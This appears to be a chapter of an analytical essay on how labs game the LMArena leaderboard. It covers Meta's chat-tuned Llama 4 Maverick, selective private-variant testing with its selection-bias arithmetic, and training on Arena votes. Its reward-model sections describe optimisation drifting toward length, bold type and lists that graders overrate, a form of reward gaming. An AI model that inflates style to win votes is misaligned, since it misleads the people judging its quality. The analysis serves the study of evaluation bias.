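A lab's place on Arena also depends on which version of a model it enters. The lab can test several versions under code names and release the one that scores best, or it can enter a version tuned to please voters and release a different one to the public. Both forms of selective submission caused public disputes in April 2025.

### Two versions of Maverick

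Meta released two models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, on the first weekend of April 2025, with weights that anyone could download. In its announcement, Meta reported that an "experimental chat version" of Maverick scored 1,417 points on Arena. Only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked higher. Researchers then noticed that the ranked version was not the one people could download. It was "optimized for conversationality", according to the Slashdot news report *Meta Got Caught Gaming AI Benchmarks*.

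Arena responded within days by releasing more than 2,000 battle results for public review and starting to test the downloadable Maverick. In a statement reproduced on 8 April by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, Arena said that Meta's interpretation of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. Arena also promised to change its rules.

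By 12 April the released Maverick ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The article warned against giving that rank too much weight, because many scores were very close and the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The released model did fairly well on an index based on other tests, ranking 15th of the 101 models that the research group Epoch AI was tracking at the time, according to its *Llama 4 Maverick*. The experimental version had dropped when Chen, Chiang and colleagues adjusted Arena's scores for style and tone, so presentation probably accounted for some of its success.

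Meta did not deny that the two versions differed. In a Verge report carried by the AI Incident Database, Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel said that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and described the ranked model as a chat-optimised version that "also performs well on LMArena". The Verge noted that Arena's rules did not explicitly forbid what Meta had done. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that the model's listed name included "Experimental", but Meta gave no warning that the downloadable model had not earned the score. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president for generative AI, rejected a separate accusation that the company had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions.

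In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit". He was leaving Meta to found a start-up, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying in the interview that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". LeCun added that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was "really upset" and lost confidence in everyone involved.

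LeCun's account and Al-Dahle's denial can both be true, because a lab can choose a different version for each test without training any of them on the test questions. Suppose one version scores 80 on a coding test and 50 on a chat test, and another scores 50 and 80. An announcement could truthfully report 80 on both tests, although no version a customer could use scores 80 on both.

### Counting the private variants

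At the end of April, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of Arena. The paper discloses that eight of its 13 authors worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta, Google and OpenAI and had entered several models of its own. The project began after the Cohere researchers noticed that their Aya Expanse model was appearing in few battles. They asked Arena about this in November 2024 and learned that some companies were testing several private variants at once.

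The audit covers about 2 million battles and 243 public models from 42 providers. Arena removes private variants from the data it publishes, so Singh and colleagues used a script to find them. From January to March 2025, it opened about 150 battles a day, 5,864 in total, and asked both models who they were. Arena discards such conversations, so the script should not have affected the ranking. As a precaution, it then asked a question with a one-word answer and voted for a tie.

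The script found 78 private models, and the researchers could identify the makers of 64. Of these, 27 appeared to belong to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, and none came from an academic lab. A smaller search of Arena's vision board found another 16 from Meta.

A model's answer about its maker can be wrong. Arena's own experimental routers, which pass prompts to other companies' models, identified themselves as products of OpenAI or Google, and the researchers had to correct the label. A model that another company had built on Llama might likewise name Meta. The evidence is also thin for seven of Meta's 27 variants, code-named unicorn-engine-1 to unicorn-engine-7, which were identified from just 18 answers in total. But the true number of variants might be higher, because the script could easily have missed some that appeared rarely. LMArena later disputed several of the paper's figures,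 but not the count of 27.

Singh and colleagues suspect that the practice began before the period their log covers. A Gemini model took first place on 14 November 2024, ChatGPT-4o replaced it on 20 November, and another Gemini model took the lead a day later. They argue that Google could hardly have regained first place so quickly without testing several versions in parallel. That is plausible, but Google might also have planned its second release before OpenAI's came out.

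The NeurIPS conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* does not name Meta and says that one provider tested 27 private variants before publishing a model that came second. Nobody outside Meta and Arena knows what the other 26 scored, how many were candidates for the same release, or whether Meta used the scores to choose between them. The count shows that Meta could have selected the highest scorer, but not how much it would have gained.

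### Who gets the battles

Private tests also give a lab more data, because every battle sends it a prompt from a real user. When Cohere tested three private variants instead of one, it collected roughly three times as many prompts.

Singh and colleagues compared models by their sampling rate, the share of a day's battles in which a model appears. The highest daily rates in their log were about 34% for a Google model and an OpenAI model, 22% for one from xAI and 18% for one from Meta. No model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI got above 3.4%.

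These maximum rates exaggerate the differences somewhat. They come from samples of only 100 to 200 battles, so the daily figures are noisy. Taking the highest of many such figures favours companies with more models in the log. New models also received extra battles by design. OpenAI's 34% was for GPT-4.5 the day after its release, while Anthropic's older Claude 3 Opus never exceeded 1.7%.

A fairer comparison is between two new open models from March 2025. On their busiest days, Google's Gemma 3 27B appeared in 16 of 151 sampled battles and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 32B appeared in 5 of 151. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large. Arena gave its highest-scoring models more battles, which may explain part of the difference, but that rule also gives more data to the companies already at the top.

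Over the whole period, OpenAI's models received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%. The table compares models by licence. "Open weights" here means downloadable under a licence that restricts use, while open-source models have permissive licences. The averages per model are the shares divided by the number of models.

| | Proprietary | Open weights | Open source |
|---|---|---|---|
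| Public models | about 120 | about 83 | 41 |
| Share of all data | 61.4% | 29.7% | 8.9% |
| Average share per model | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Retired by April 2025 | 80% | 88–89% | 88–89% |
| Retired without notice | about 50% | 87% | 88% |

The imbalance in data was much larger between companies than between individual models. The average proprietary model received about 1.4 times as much data as the average open-weight one. OpenAI and Google received far more than other providers, mainly because they had many models on the platform and those models often ranked high.

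Two labs can get different amounts of data even from the same number of battles. A lab that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt Arena sends to it, while a lab whose model was hosted by someone else had to rely on public releases or ask Arena for a sample of up to 20%.

### Models that quietly disappear

Singh and colleagues counted a model as retired if it averaged ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025. That applied to 205 of the 243 public models, although Arena's software listed only 47 as retired. The 205 can't all have been "silently deprecated", as the paper describes them, because 205 and 47 add up to more than 243. The percentages in its appendix imply that about 38 of the 205 were among those 47 and about 167 had been retired without notice.

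The corrected figures still show unequal treatment, but mostly in who was told that their models had been retired. Arena had retired most models of every kind, including 80% of the proprietary ones, but its official list of retired models included nearly a third of the proprietary models and almost none of the open ones.

Retiring a model affects the ranking because the model's score then depends on old votes. Singh and colleagues simulated this with four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. With equal numbers of each task, B would win 55% of their battles. If D retires while users are mostly asking for the first task, B's recorded win rate against D stays at nearly 90%, because the two have no more battles. In the simulation, retiring D halfway through produced a completely different order and changed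 the positions even of models that had stayed.

Arena's prompts change over time. The share in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so if a model unusually good at Russian had been retired early, its rating would have reflected little of that strength. Results for unchanged models showed that voters' standards also changed over roughly the same period.

A second simulation tested what happens when retiring models leaves few links between those in the comparison graph. With seven models and 2,000 battles, the Bradley–Terry fit recovered the true order when every pair could meet, but put the four lowest-rated models in the wrong order when only certain pairs could. The researchers chose the models' strengths and the links between them, so the result shows what could happen to a sparse graph, and they did not find that Arena's own graph had split.

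Arena's methods partly guard against a split. In August 2025 Arena explained that it still counts battles involving retired models when it calculates scores, so a retired model's old results can still link two other models. The month before, it had improved the weighting that offsets unequal pairing, which also widened the margins of error. Neither measure can show how a retired model would do on today's prompts.

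### The best of 27

Testing many variants would raise a lab's score even if they were all equally good. Suppose a lab tests 27 identical models and each score has a standard error of 10 points, which corresponds to about 1,200 decisive votes in even battles. For any one model, there is a 97.5% chance that luck adds less than 19.6 points. The chance that luck adds less than this to all 27 is

0.975²⁷ ≈ 50%

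The highest score therefore has a 50% chance of being at least 19.6 points too high, and the average error is about 20 points. The next table shows how this average error grows with the number of identical variants.

| Variants tested | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 27 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the top score, in points | 0 | 6 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 22 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few tests. Testing ten variants raises the top score by 15 points, and testing another 17 adds only 5 more. Collecting four times as many votes on each variant would halve the error in its score.

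In March 2025, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small Cohere model that accepts images, to Arena without disclosing that they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so the margin on the difference was about 30. Identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. The experiment therefore illustrates ordinary sampling error, but a lab that published only the higher score would still gain several places.

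They also submitted two versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, each slightly better than the other on some internal tests. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. The margin of error on that 38-point difference is about 34 points, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version.

### How much of the gain is real

In practice a lab's variants do differ, and choosing the top score then tends to pick a better model as well as a luckier one. Let t be the standard deviation of the variants' true scores and s the standard error of each measurement. The measured scores then have a variance of t² + s², and the share of the winner's apparent advantage that is real is, on average,

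t² / (t² + s²)

Statisticians use the same weighting to combine an overall result with a result from a category with little data. The table applies it to the best of 27 variants when s is 10 points. The apparent gain is the winner's measured lead over the average variant.

| True spread between variants (t) | Apparent gain | Real part | Due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 | 22 | 4 | 18 |
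| 10 | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 | 45 | 36 | 9 |
| 30 | 63 | 57 | 6 |

As the variants differ more, the total gain rises but the part due to luck falls. Singh and colleagues call the entire gain a bias. In one of their examples, a lab tests 50 variants with a true spread of 20 points and 3,000 votes each, and they estimate the bias at about 56 points. This is too high because their formula, s√(2 ln N) for N variants, is an approximation for very large N. The correct gain is about 47 points, and about 43 of those are real because the selected model would keep them in future votes.

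Testing several variants and submitting the best can make the ranking unfair if only some labs can do it, even when the gain is real. Suppose company A's variants average 1,200 points and company B's average 1,210, both with a true spread of 20. A tests 27 variants and releases the winner, whose true score is about 1,236. B tests none and releases one at random, with an expected score of 1,210. A's model scores 26 points higher, although B's variants are better on average and B could have reached about 1,246 by testing 27 too. Singh and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in a simulation.

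A gain can also be real on Arena without being useful elsewhere. If the variants differ mainly in length or friendliness, a lab that picks the winner is picking the style voters like best. In the formula, t measures only differences in what voters choose.

### When fresh votes correct the score

After a model's release, new votes arrive that played no part in its selection, so luck no longer favours it. If the fit keeps the votes from private testing, the part of the score due to luck shrinks roughly in proportion:

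remaining error = initial error × private votes / (private votes + fresh votes)

Suppose a lab submits the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants, each tested with 1,200 private votes, and its initial score is 20 points too high. The error falls to 10 points after 1,200 new votes, 7.5 after 2,000 and 2 after 10,800. Even an error of 7.5 points is larger than Gemini 4 Carbon's lead in mid-November 2026.

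Dropping the private votes would remove the error at once, but the score would be less precise until enough new votes came in. Arena has made a similar change at least once. On 12 July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on its code, vision, document and search boards using only votes from 1 July onwards. Arena didn't give a reason in the changelog.

Fresh votes don't help if they go to a different model from the one people can use. With more votes on the experimental Maverick, readers would have had a more accurate measure of its appeal but learned nothing about the downloadable version. Fresh votes also come too late for launch announcements, which quote the first score. And if a lab replaces its leading model every few months, the newest one always has few fresh votes, so readers keep seeing a score calculated soon after the lab selected the model.

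### Arena's reply

Arena first responded on social media, saying that it published only the score of the model a lab released, so labs could not report their highest test result. Willison objected that this missed the most interesting point in the paper. A lab can still look at the private scores, release the model that scored highest and leave the other scores unpublished. The rule prevents a lab from presenting one model's score as another's, but it doesn't limit how many models the lab can test.

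LMArena later published a longer answer, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It covered several disputes, and LMArena was right about some of them.

LMArena denied having an unstated policy, saying its rules for unreleased models had been public for over a year. This is largely true. The rules that LMSYS (2024) published on 1 March allowed a company to test an unreleased model anonymously and withdraw it, and LMSYS would share the result privately. But LMArena promised to state explicitly that every provider may test multiple variants, which suggests that the earlier rules left this unclear.

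LMArena also rejected the charge of favouring large companies. It said that any provider could submit as many variants as the system had room for, and that large labs submitted more because they developed more. LMArena had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January, two to three times as many as it had for xAI or OpenAI. That count weakens the claim that LMArena refused to let Cohere take part, but it doesn't show that smaller labs had known about private testing, because Cohere had never tested privately before 2025 and submitted several variants specifically for the audit.

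The main statistical dispute was over the size of the advantage. According to a summary box in the paper, testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but the main text gives about 50 points for 20 variants. LMArena replied that the simulated scores and their spread were unrelated to real Arena models, and estimated that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. Singh and colleagues' formula gives 17.7 points for the same case. The correct average for 50 identical models is about 14, so the two sides are closer than the 100-point claim suggests. But LMArena's figure covers only luck. The total advantage also depends on how much a lab's variants differ, which only the labs and Arena know.

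LMArena argued that any larger gain must come from real improvement, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This defence is fair if Arena's votes measure what the model's users want, but weaker if the model has learned to appeal to Arena's visitors in particular, as Meta's experimental version apparently had.

LMArena pointed out that the confidence intervals for the identical copies of Aya Vision overlapped and that the difference between their scores was within the expected noise. This doesn't contradict the paper's narrower point that a lab could choose to publish the luckier result.

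The disagreement over open models is mostly about definitions. LMArena objected to a claim that open-source models had received 8.8% of battles, when by its count open models had received 40.9%. The paper's current text lists open-source and open-weight models separately, and their shares total 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena explained the unequal sampling by saying that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. It also disputed a result about training on Arena data, because the researchers had measured it on a fixed set of questions with an AI judge.

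Singh and colleagues showed that a few companies had much more opportunity than others to select their best model. They had no access to private scores except those from Cohere's own test submissions, so they could not show how often a company had used such scores to gain a place. This evidence does not support the strongest press coverage, 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, which described the ranking as "frequently manipulated by powerful companies".

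### What the rules allow now

In May 2025, LMArena said that all providers could test multiple variants. If a lab tested more than ten in parallel, LMArena would mark the released model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. A lab could avoid the label by testing exactly ten, and ten equally good variants would still give it about three-quarters of the boost from 27. In September, LMArena replaced this rule with a "preliminary" tag for any model that had first appeared anonymously, however many variants the lab had tested. The tag stays until the model has "enough" fresh votes, a number the current policy doesn't specify.

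Singh and colleagues had made five recommendations. The table compares them with the current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation from the audit | Arena's current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every private score, with no withdrawals | A lab can withdraw an unreleased model, and Arena shares its results privately |
| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time | No fixed cap, only the limits of the system |
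| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No quotas; Arena decides which models to retire |
| Favour the pairs whose results are least certain | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Only the last recommendation became a rule in full. The retirement criteria have become looser since May 2025, when LMArena said it might retire a model after 3,000 votes if its maker had two newer ones in the same series, or if more than three providers offered better models at the same price or less. The current policy mentions newer and cheaper models only as examples of possible reasons for retirement. Arena has also become less specific about sampling. In April 2026, its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still gave new and leading models as examples of those that might appear more often, but the current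 version omits them.

Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models. Private variants can therefore appear in up to 80% of battles.

Outsiders can't check most of this. In its May 2025 policy, Arena promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard, but under its current policy it releases only portions of its data. Even the full votes would not show which company owned an unreleased variant, because Arena had planned to label such models "anonymous".

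The rules against ranking one model and releasing another are much stricter. To appear on the leaderboard, a model must be publicly available through its weights, a paid API or a consumer service. A lab can get a score slightly earlier by offering the model on Arena itself, but it must publicly commit to a wider release within two weeks and confirm in writing that the released model will be identical to the tested one. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Each model must stay available for at least 30 days.

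Under these rules, the experimental Maverick could not have kept second place while Meta released something else. But Meta could still test 27 variants, release the one with the highest score and leave the other 26 unpublished. A lab also can't stop the test of a public model once it has begun, so it has to do any selecting before release.

### Attempts that count

In chess, every rated game counts toward a player's rating. A player who entered tournaments under 27 names and kept only the highest rating would be cheating, even if every game had been honest. That rating would also be too high at first, for the same reason as the score of the luckiest of 27 identical models, and would tend to fall with further games.

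Other sports, such as the long jump, do count only an athlete's best valid attempt. But the rules fix how many attempts the finalists get, so one athlete's only jump isn't compared with the best of another's 27, and spectators see every attempt.

Arena argues in its *FAQ* that AI companies test many variations behind closed doors anyway, and that doing it on Arena lets the public influence the choice. LMArena also stresses that it ranks only publicly released models. If private testing only helps a company choose a model, there is little reason to limit the number of tests or expect the results to be published. However, votes from private tests have also counted towards a model's first public score. LMArena confirmed in its reply that it used to announce such models once they had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing.

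As a modest remedy that would still allow private testing, Arena could publish how many variants a lab tried before each release and how many votes each received. Readers could then estimate how much of the released model's first score was luck. With 1,200 votes per variant, the score of a lab's only tested variant would need no correction, while the score of the best of 27 similar variants might need a correction of up to 20 points.

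## Training on votes: how a ranking becomes a target

Testing private variants lets a lab pick the best-liked of the models it already has. A lab can also use votes in post-training to change its models. To do this, it obtains battle data, fits a reward model to it, trains its own model to earn higher rewards, and chooses among the resulting checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training) by how well it expects each to do on Arena.

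### From a vote to a changed model

Some of Arena's data is public, but labs with models on the platform get more. Three months after its launch, Arena had about 53,000 votes and released a dataset of conversations, according to its blog. By spring 2025, Singh and colleagues had records of 567,319 requests that Arena had sent to Cohere's servers, and Arena had given Cohere the full conversations and votes from another 43,729 battles. A lab can learn what visitors ask for from the requests alone, but it needs the votes to learn which answers they like.

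Labs can also pay for information. Arena's AI Evaluations service gives customers traceable test samples, and IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026) lists improving models among the service's uses. Yupp, a competitor, let people use many models for free and sold evaluations to AI labs. Some labs paid, but Yupp closed in March 2026 because demand was too low.

Once the reward model has learned to predict the votes, the lab can use it in several ways:

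- In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to a prompt and the reward model picks one.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.
- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) has the model write new answers throughout training and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

DPO and PPO both limit how far the model moves from its starting point. Without this limit, the model would tend to produce answers that the reward model overrates.

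Finally, the lab has to choose a checkpoint. Collecting thousands of votes on each one is slow, so a lab may use a substitute such as ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena with an AI judge instead of voters. Its ranking of existing models correlates 98.6% with Arena's. But if each prompt counts as one vote, the margin of error on an even match is about 4 percentage points, or 30 Arena points, so a lab that uses ArenaHard to choose between similar checkpoints will often pick one that scored higher by chance.

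### Adding Arena data to a small model

Singh and colleagues tested how much Arena data could help. They fine-tuned three copies of the 7-billion-parameter base model behind Cohere's Command family, changing only the mixture of training examples. The mixture combined Arena battles with Cohere's own examples, which covered following instructions, mathematics, code and various languages. Each copy trained on about 166,000 examples, in 1,300 steps of 128.

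GPT-4o then compared each copy's ArenaHard answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The highest win rate is 26 percentage points above the lowest, a relative increase of 112%. On Arena's scale, the model started 205 points behind Llama and drew level with it, and three-quarters of that gain came with the first 30% of Arena data. Singh and colleagues tested only these three mixtures and did not tune the training settings, so they regard the gain as a lower bound.

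"The Leaderboard Illusion" concludes that the benefit of training on Arena data is specific to Arena, because MMLU scores did not improve. The evidence doesn't establish this. A model can become much better at answering open-ended requests without learning new facts, so MMLU is a poor test of whether the improvement extends beyond Arena. Chat requests from a different group of users would have been a better test. Part of the gain may also come from imitating stronger models. If the Arena examples included their answers, the 7-billion-parameter model could have learned to write better answers without learning what Arena's voters in particular prefer.

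LMArena objected that the experiment used no human votes, so it does not support a claim of a 112% gain on Arena itself. The objection is fair despite the 98.6% correlation, which describes models that companies had trained in many different ways and may not hold for a model that has just trained on similar prompts. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) also found that AI judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety, and that their preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge or instruction following. If Arena data mainly changed the model's style, GPT-4o may have rewarded the change more than people would.

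### Prompts that come back

Arena's visitors can ask anything, but they often repeat each other's prompts, which makes the leaderboard easier to train for. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-prompt conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates cut the total by 20% on average and by 26.5% in March. Of the December prompts, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting near-duplicates.

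Memorising old prompts would bring only a modest gain. If 9% of a month's prompts repeat earlier ones, and training raises a model's win rate on those from 50% to 60%, its overall win rate rises from 50% to 50.9%, or about 6 Arena points. That could change the order at the top of the board, but it is far smaller than the gain on ArenaHard.

Knowing what kinds of requests to expect could help a lab more. Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which ruled out many long documents. Many of its users were developers. One released sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. A lab could give more weight to training data on popular subjects, or write synthetic examples that resemble Arena's prompts, without training on any battles.

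Arena could look for memorisation by comparing each model's win rate on repeated prompts with its win rate on new ones. Older models would provide a baseline, since some repeated prompts may be easier. A model that did unusually well on prompts from just before its release would probably have trained on them.

### A reward model that likes lists

The reward model may learn something other than what the lab intended. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that preferred answers in Arena data averaged 192 words and rejected ones averaged 160. A reward model can learn from this to score longer answers higher, whatever the extra words contain.

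Zhang and colleagues tested how little data it takes to teach a reward model such a preference. They started with UltraFeedback, a public set of AI-judged comparisons, and removed every example that contained the format they were studying. They then added a small number of pairs of answers that were identical except that the preferred one had bold type or a list. They tested the trained model on 200 new pairs that differed only in that format. An unbiased model would choose the formatted answer half the time.

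| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Chose the answer with bold type | Chose the answer with a list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

The dataset had 71,600 pairs before the removal, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. That was enough because nothing else in the data contradicted them. With the formatted answers removed, the remaining comparisons did not show how much bold type was worth. The added pairs all showed the same preference about bold type, with no difference in content to obscure it.

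In Arena votes, the association between format and winning is weaker than in the experiment's data, and it is mixed with real differences in content. The experiment therefore shows how easily a reward model can learn a bias toward formatting, but not how strong that bias would be if the model were trained on Arena votes.

Zhang and colleagues next used their reward models to train chatbots. They had Llama 3 8B write five answers to each of 59,000 prompts, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained Llama on those pairs with DPO. Every trained model used more bold type and lists than the original Llama, even with the reward model trained without added pairs, so cleaning the comparison data did not prevent the increase.

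The effect was stronger when the model wrote new answers during training. In a second experiment, the researchers ran DPO in three rounds of 20,000 prompts, with fresh answers each time. After the first round, the model was about as biased as one trained on all 60,000 prompts in a single batch, and later rounds increased the bias further. PPO also produced more formatting than ordinary DPO, but it had a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model (an initial coefficient of 0.01, compared with 0.1), which may explain some of the difference.

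### Why style moves so easily

A simple model explains why optimisation changes style so readily. Suppose the reward for an answer is

reward = q + bz

where q is the answer's quality, z is a style feature such as length, and b is the weight the reward model gives that feature. Among the answers the starting model writes, q and z are independent and normally distributed, with variances Vq and Vz. Training then maximises

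average reward − k × distance from the starting model

Here k is the strength of the penalty. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

The solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(reward/k), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Because the reward is a sum, this factor splits into e^(q/k) for quality and e^(bz/k) for style, and the two can be treated separately. With q measured from its starting average, the exponent of the new distribution of quality is

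−q²/(2Vq) + q/k = −(q − Vq/k)²/(2Vq) + a constant

This is a normal distribution with the same variance as before and an average that is higher by Vq/k. The same step works for style, so

- quality shifts by Vq/k
- style shifts by bVz/k

When a feature varies widely across the starting model's answers, training shifts it a lot. Many of those answers already have plenty of the feature, so training only has to make them more common.

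Suppose the reward is measured in log-odds of winning a vote, quality has a standard deviation of 0.2 (35 Arena points), and each extra 100 tokens adds 0.1 (17 points). If k is 0.2, quality improves by its variance divided by k, which is 0.04/0.2 = 0.2, or 35 points. The change in length depends on how much the starting model's answers vary in length.

| Standard deviation of length | Change in average length | Points from length | Points from quality |
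|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | +12.5 tokens | 2 | 35 |
| 200 tokens | +200 tokens | 35 | 35 |
| 400 tokens | +800 tokens | 139 | 35 |

The reward for 100 extra tokens is the same in every row. Training on this reward makes the model's answers much longer if their lengths already vary widely, but hardly any longer if they are all about the same length.

Both shifts grow at the same rate as the penalty weakens. Style therefore starts to change at the first step of training, even while the lab can still improve quality. In practice, quality is likely to fall behind style as training goes on, because a model can add a list to almost any answer, but training can't make a correct proof more common if the model never writes one.

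Optimising for style also uses up some of the distance the model can move. In the middle row, the total distance is (Vq + b²Vz)/(2k²) = 1, and half of it goes on length. If the lab removed length from the reward and allowed the same distance, quality would rise by 49 points instead of 35. The model would score lower on a board that rewards length, where it had gained 70 points in total, but higher on one that fully adjusts for length.

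Zhang and colleagues tried to remove formatting from the reward in a similar way. They trained a reward model to produce separate scores for quality and format, with an extra term that pushed any link with bold type or lists into the format score, which they could then discard. Without this correction, the reward model chose the answer with bold type 89% of the time and the one with a list 92.5% of the time. With it, these rates fell to 50.5% and 53%, and the model did about as well as before on a standard reward-model test. Deleting all the formatted examples also removed the bias, but it discarded 57% of the data and made the reward model worse.

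In a reward model's ranking of eight chatbots, correcting the model moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from third place to first and Llama 3 70B from second to fifth. Anyone using the uncorrected model to predict which checkpoint people would prefer would have been partly measuring how much each checkpoint used bold type and lists.

### Nine reward models, tested on real voters

Unlike these two experiments, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) put its trained models in front of Arena's public. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the general name for training against a reward model. The team, which included two of Arena's founders, wanted a cheap test that predicts which reward model will produce the chatbot people like best. They called the resulting benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations.

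The researchers started with Llama 3.1 8B and 8,000 prompts, 7,000 from Arena and the rest from tests of knowledge and mathematics. Llama generated 16 answers to each prompt. Nine reward models scored the same answers, and the researchers used each one's scores to build a set of preferred and rejected answers. They then trained a separate copy of Llama on each set with DPO. For six days in September 2024, Arena's visitors compared the nine copies and three unmodified Llama models without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes.

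| Reward model used in training | Arena score | Change from Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 1,216 | +38 |
| Athene 8B | 1,209 | +31 |
| InternLM2 7B | 1,204 | +26 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 1,200 | +22 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 1,189 | +11 |
| Skywork 8B | 1,176 | −2 |
| Skywork 27B | 1,173 | −5 |
| InternLM2 20B | 1,173 | −5 |
| Nemotron 340B | 1,172 | −6 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the margin on a difference between two scores is about 14. The top four reward models clearly helped, and the bottom four had no detectable effect. The best one raised the small Llama's score to within 12 points of that of Llama 3.1 70B, a model almost nine times its size. The trained Llama would be expected to win 55% of votes against the original version.

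All nine copies trained on the same Arena prompts, so the prompts alone were not enough to raise a model's score. The difference came from how the reward model scored responses. This doesn't contradict the Cohere experiment, which began with a base model that had not yet learned to chat and could improve more from any good examples.

Frick and colleagues then found that the best predictor of these scores was a reward model's accuracy on individual votes, meaning how often it picked the same answer as the voter. On 16,038 votes from 6,120 people, even the most accurate of the nine reward models agreed with the voter only two-thirds of the time. A reward model's ability to rank 20 well-known chatbots correctly barely predicted how useful it would be in training. This makes sense because in training it has to choose between two answers from the same model, so correctly ranking GPT-4o above a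 small Llama doesn't help.

Scores on RewardBench, then the standard test of reward models, were negatively correlated with the results. A lab that picked its reward model from the top of RewardBench's leaderboard would have risked choosing one that did not raise its Arena score.

The new benchmark's overall correlation with the Arena scores was 0.77, but with only nine reward models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures across many kinds of prompt, and the highest of many correlations tends to look better than it is. Four of the researchers had helped to build Athene, which came first. That connection can't have affected the votes, because voters didn't know which model they were judging.

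Frick and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to other training methods. In their set-up, the preferred answer was always the one with the highest reward out of 16, which is close to best-of-n sampling. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that tests of reward models predict results well for best-of-n sampling but poorly for PPO. Under PPO, some of the top-scoring reward models did not improve the chatbot at all, particularly when the reward model and the chatbot had different starting points. A lab that uses PPO may therefore still need to train a full model and collect votes to find out whether its reward model works. Arena says such training runs cost hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars.

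### Longer answers and correct answers

The calculation of how far style moves assumed that quality and length are independent. Frick and colleagues' data allow a rough check. They paired correct and incorrect answers from the same model and measured how often each reward model picked the correct one. A simple rule that rewards length, included for comparison, picked the correct answer 46% of the time overall and 31% on coding problems.

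Among one model's answers to a coding problem, then, longer ones are more likely to be wrong. When quality and length are correlated like this, quality shifts by (Vq + bC)/k, where C is their covariance. When C is negative, rewarding length reduces the gain in quality. With a correlation of −0.5 and the numbers from the middle row of the length table, quality would improve by 17 points instead of 35.

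Choosing from more candidates can also produce worse answers. On a set of programming problems, Frick and colleagues used reward models to choose from up to 32 answers. For many of the reward models, the share of correct choices rose at first and then fell as the number of candidates grew. A larger set is more likely to include a correct program, but also a wrong one that the reward model scores too highly.

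In the same data, the reward model that best predicted votes, Athene 70B, also picked the correct answer most often, 69% of the time. That is encouraging for labs that train on preferences, but predicting votes and recognising correct answers are still different abilities. When the researchers used style-controlled Arena scores as the outcome, accuracy on votes predicted them slightly less well, while the tests of correctness predicted as well as before. Part of what a vote-trained reward model contributes is therefore probably style.

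### What labs have put in writing

Few public documents connect a particular model to Arena data. The table separates company disclosures, press reports and researchers' inferences.

| Practice | Company | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Training on prompts from LMSYS chats | Google | Disclosed in a technical report |
| Ranking a version tuned for conversation | Meta | Disclosed at the launch of Llama 4 |
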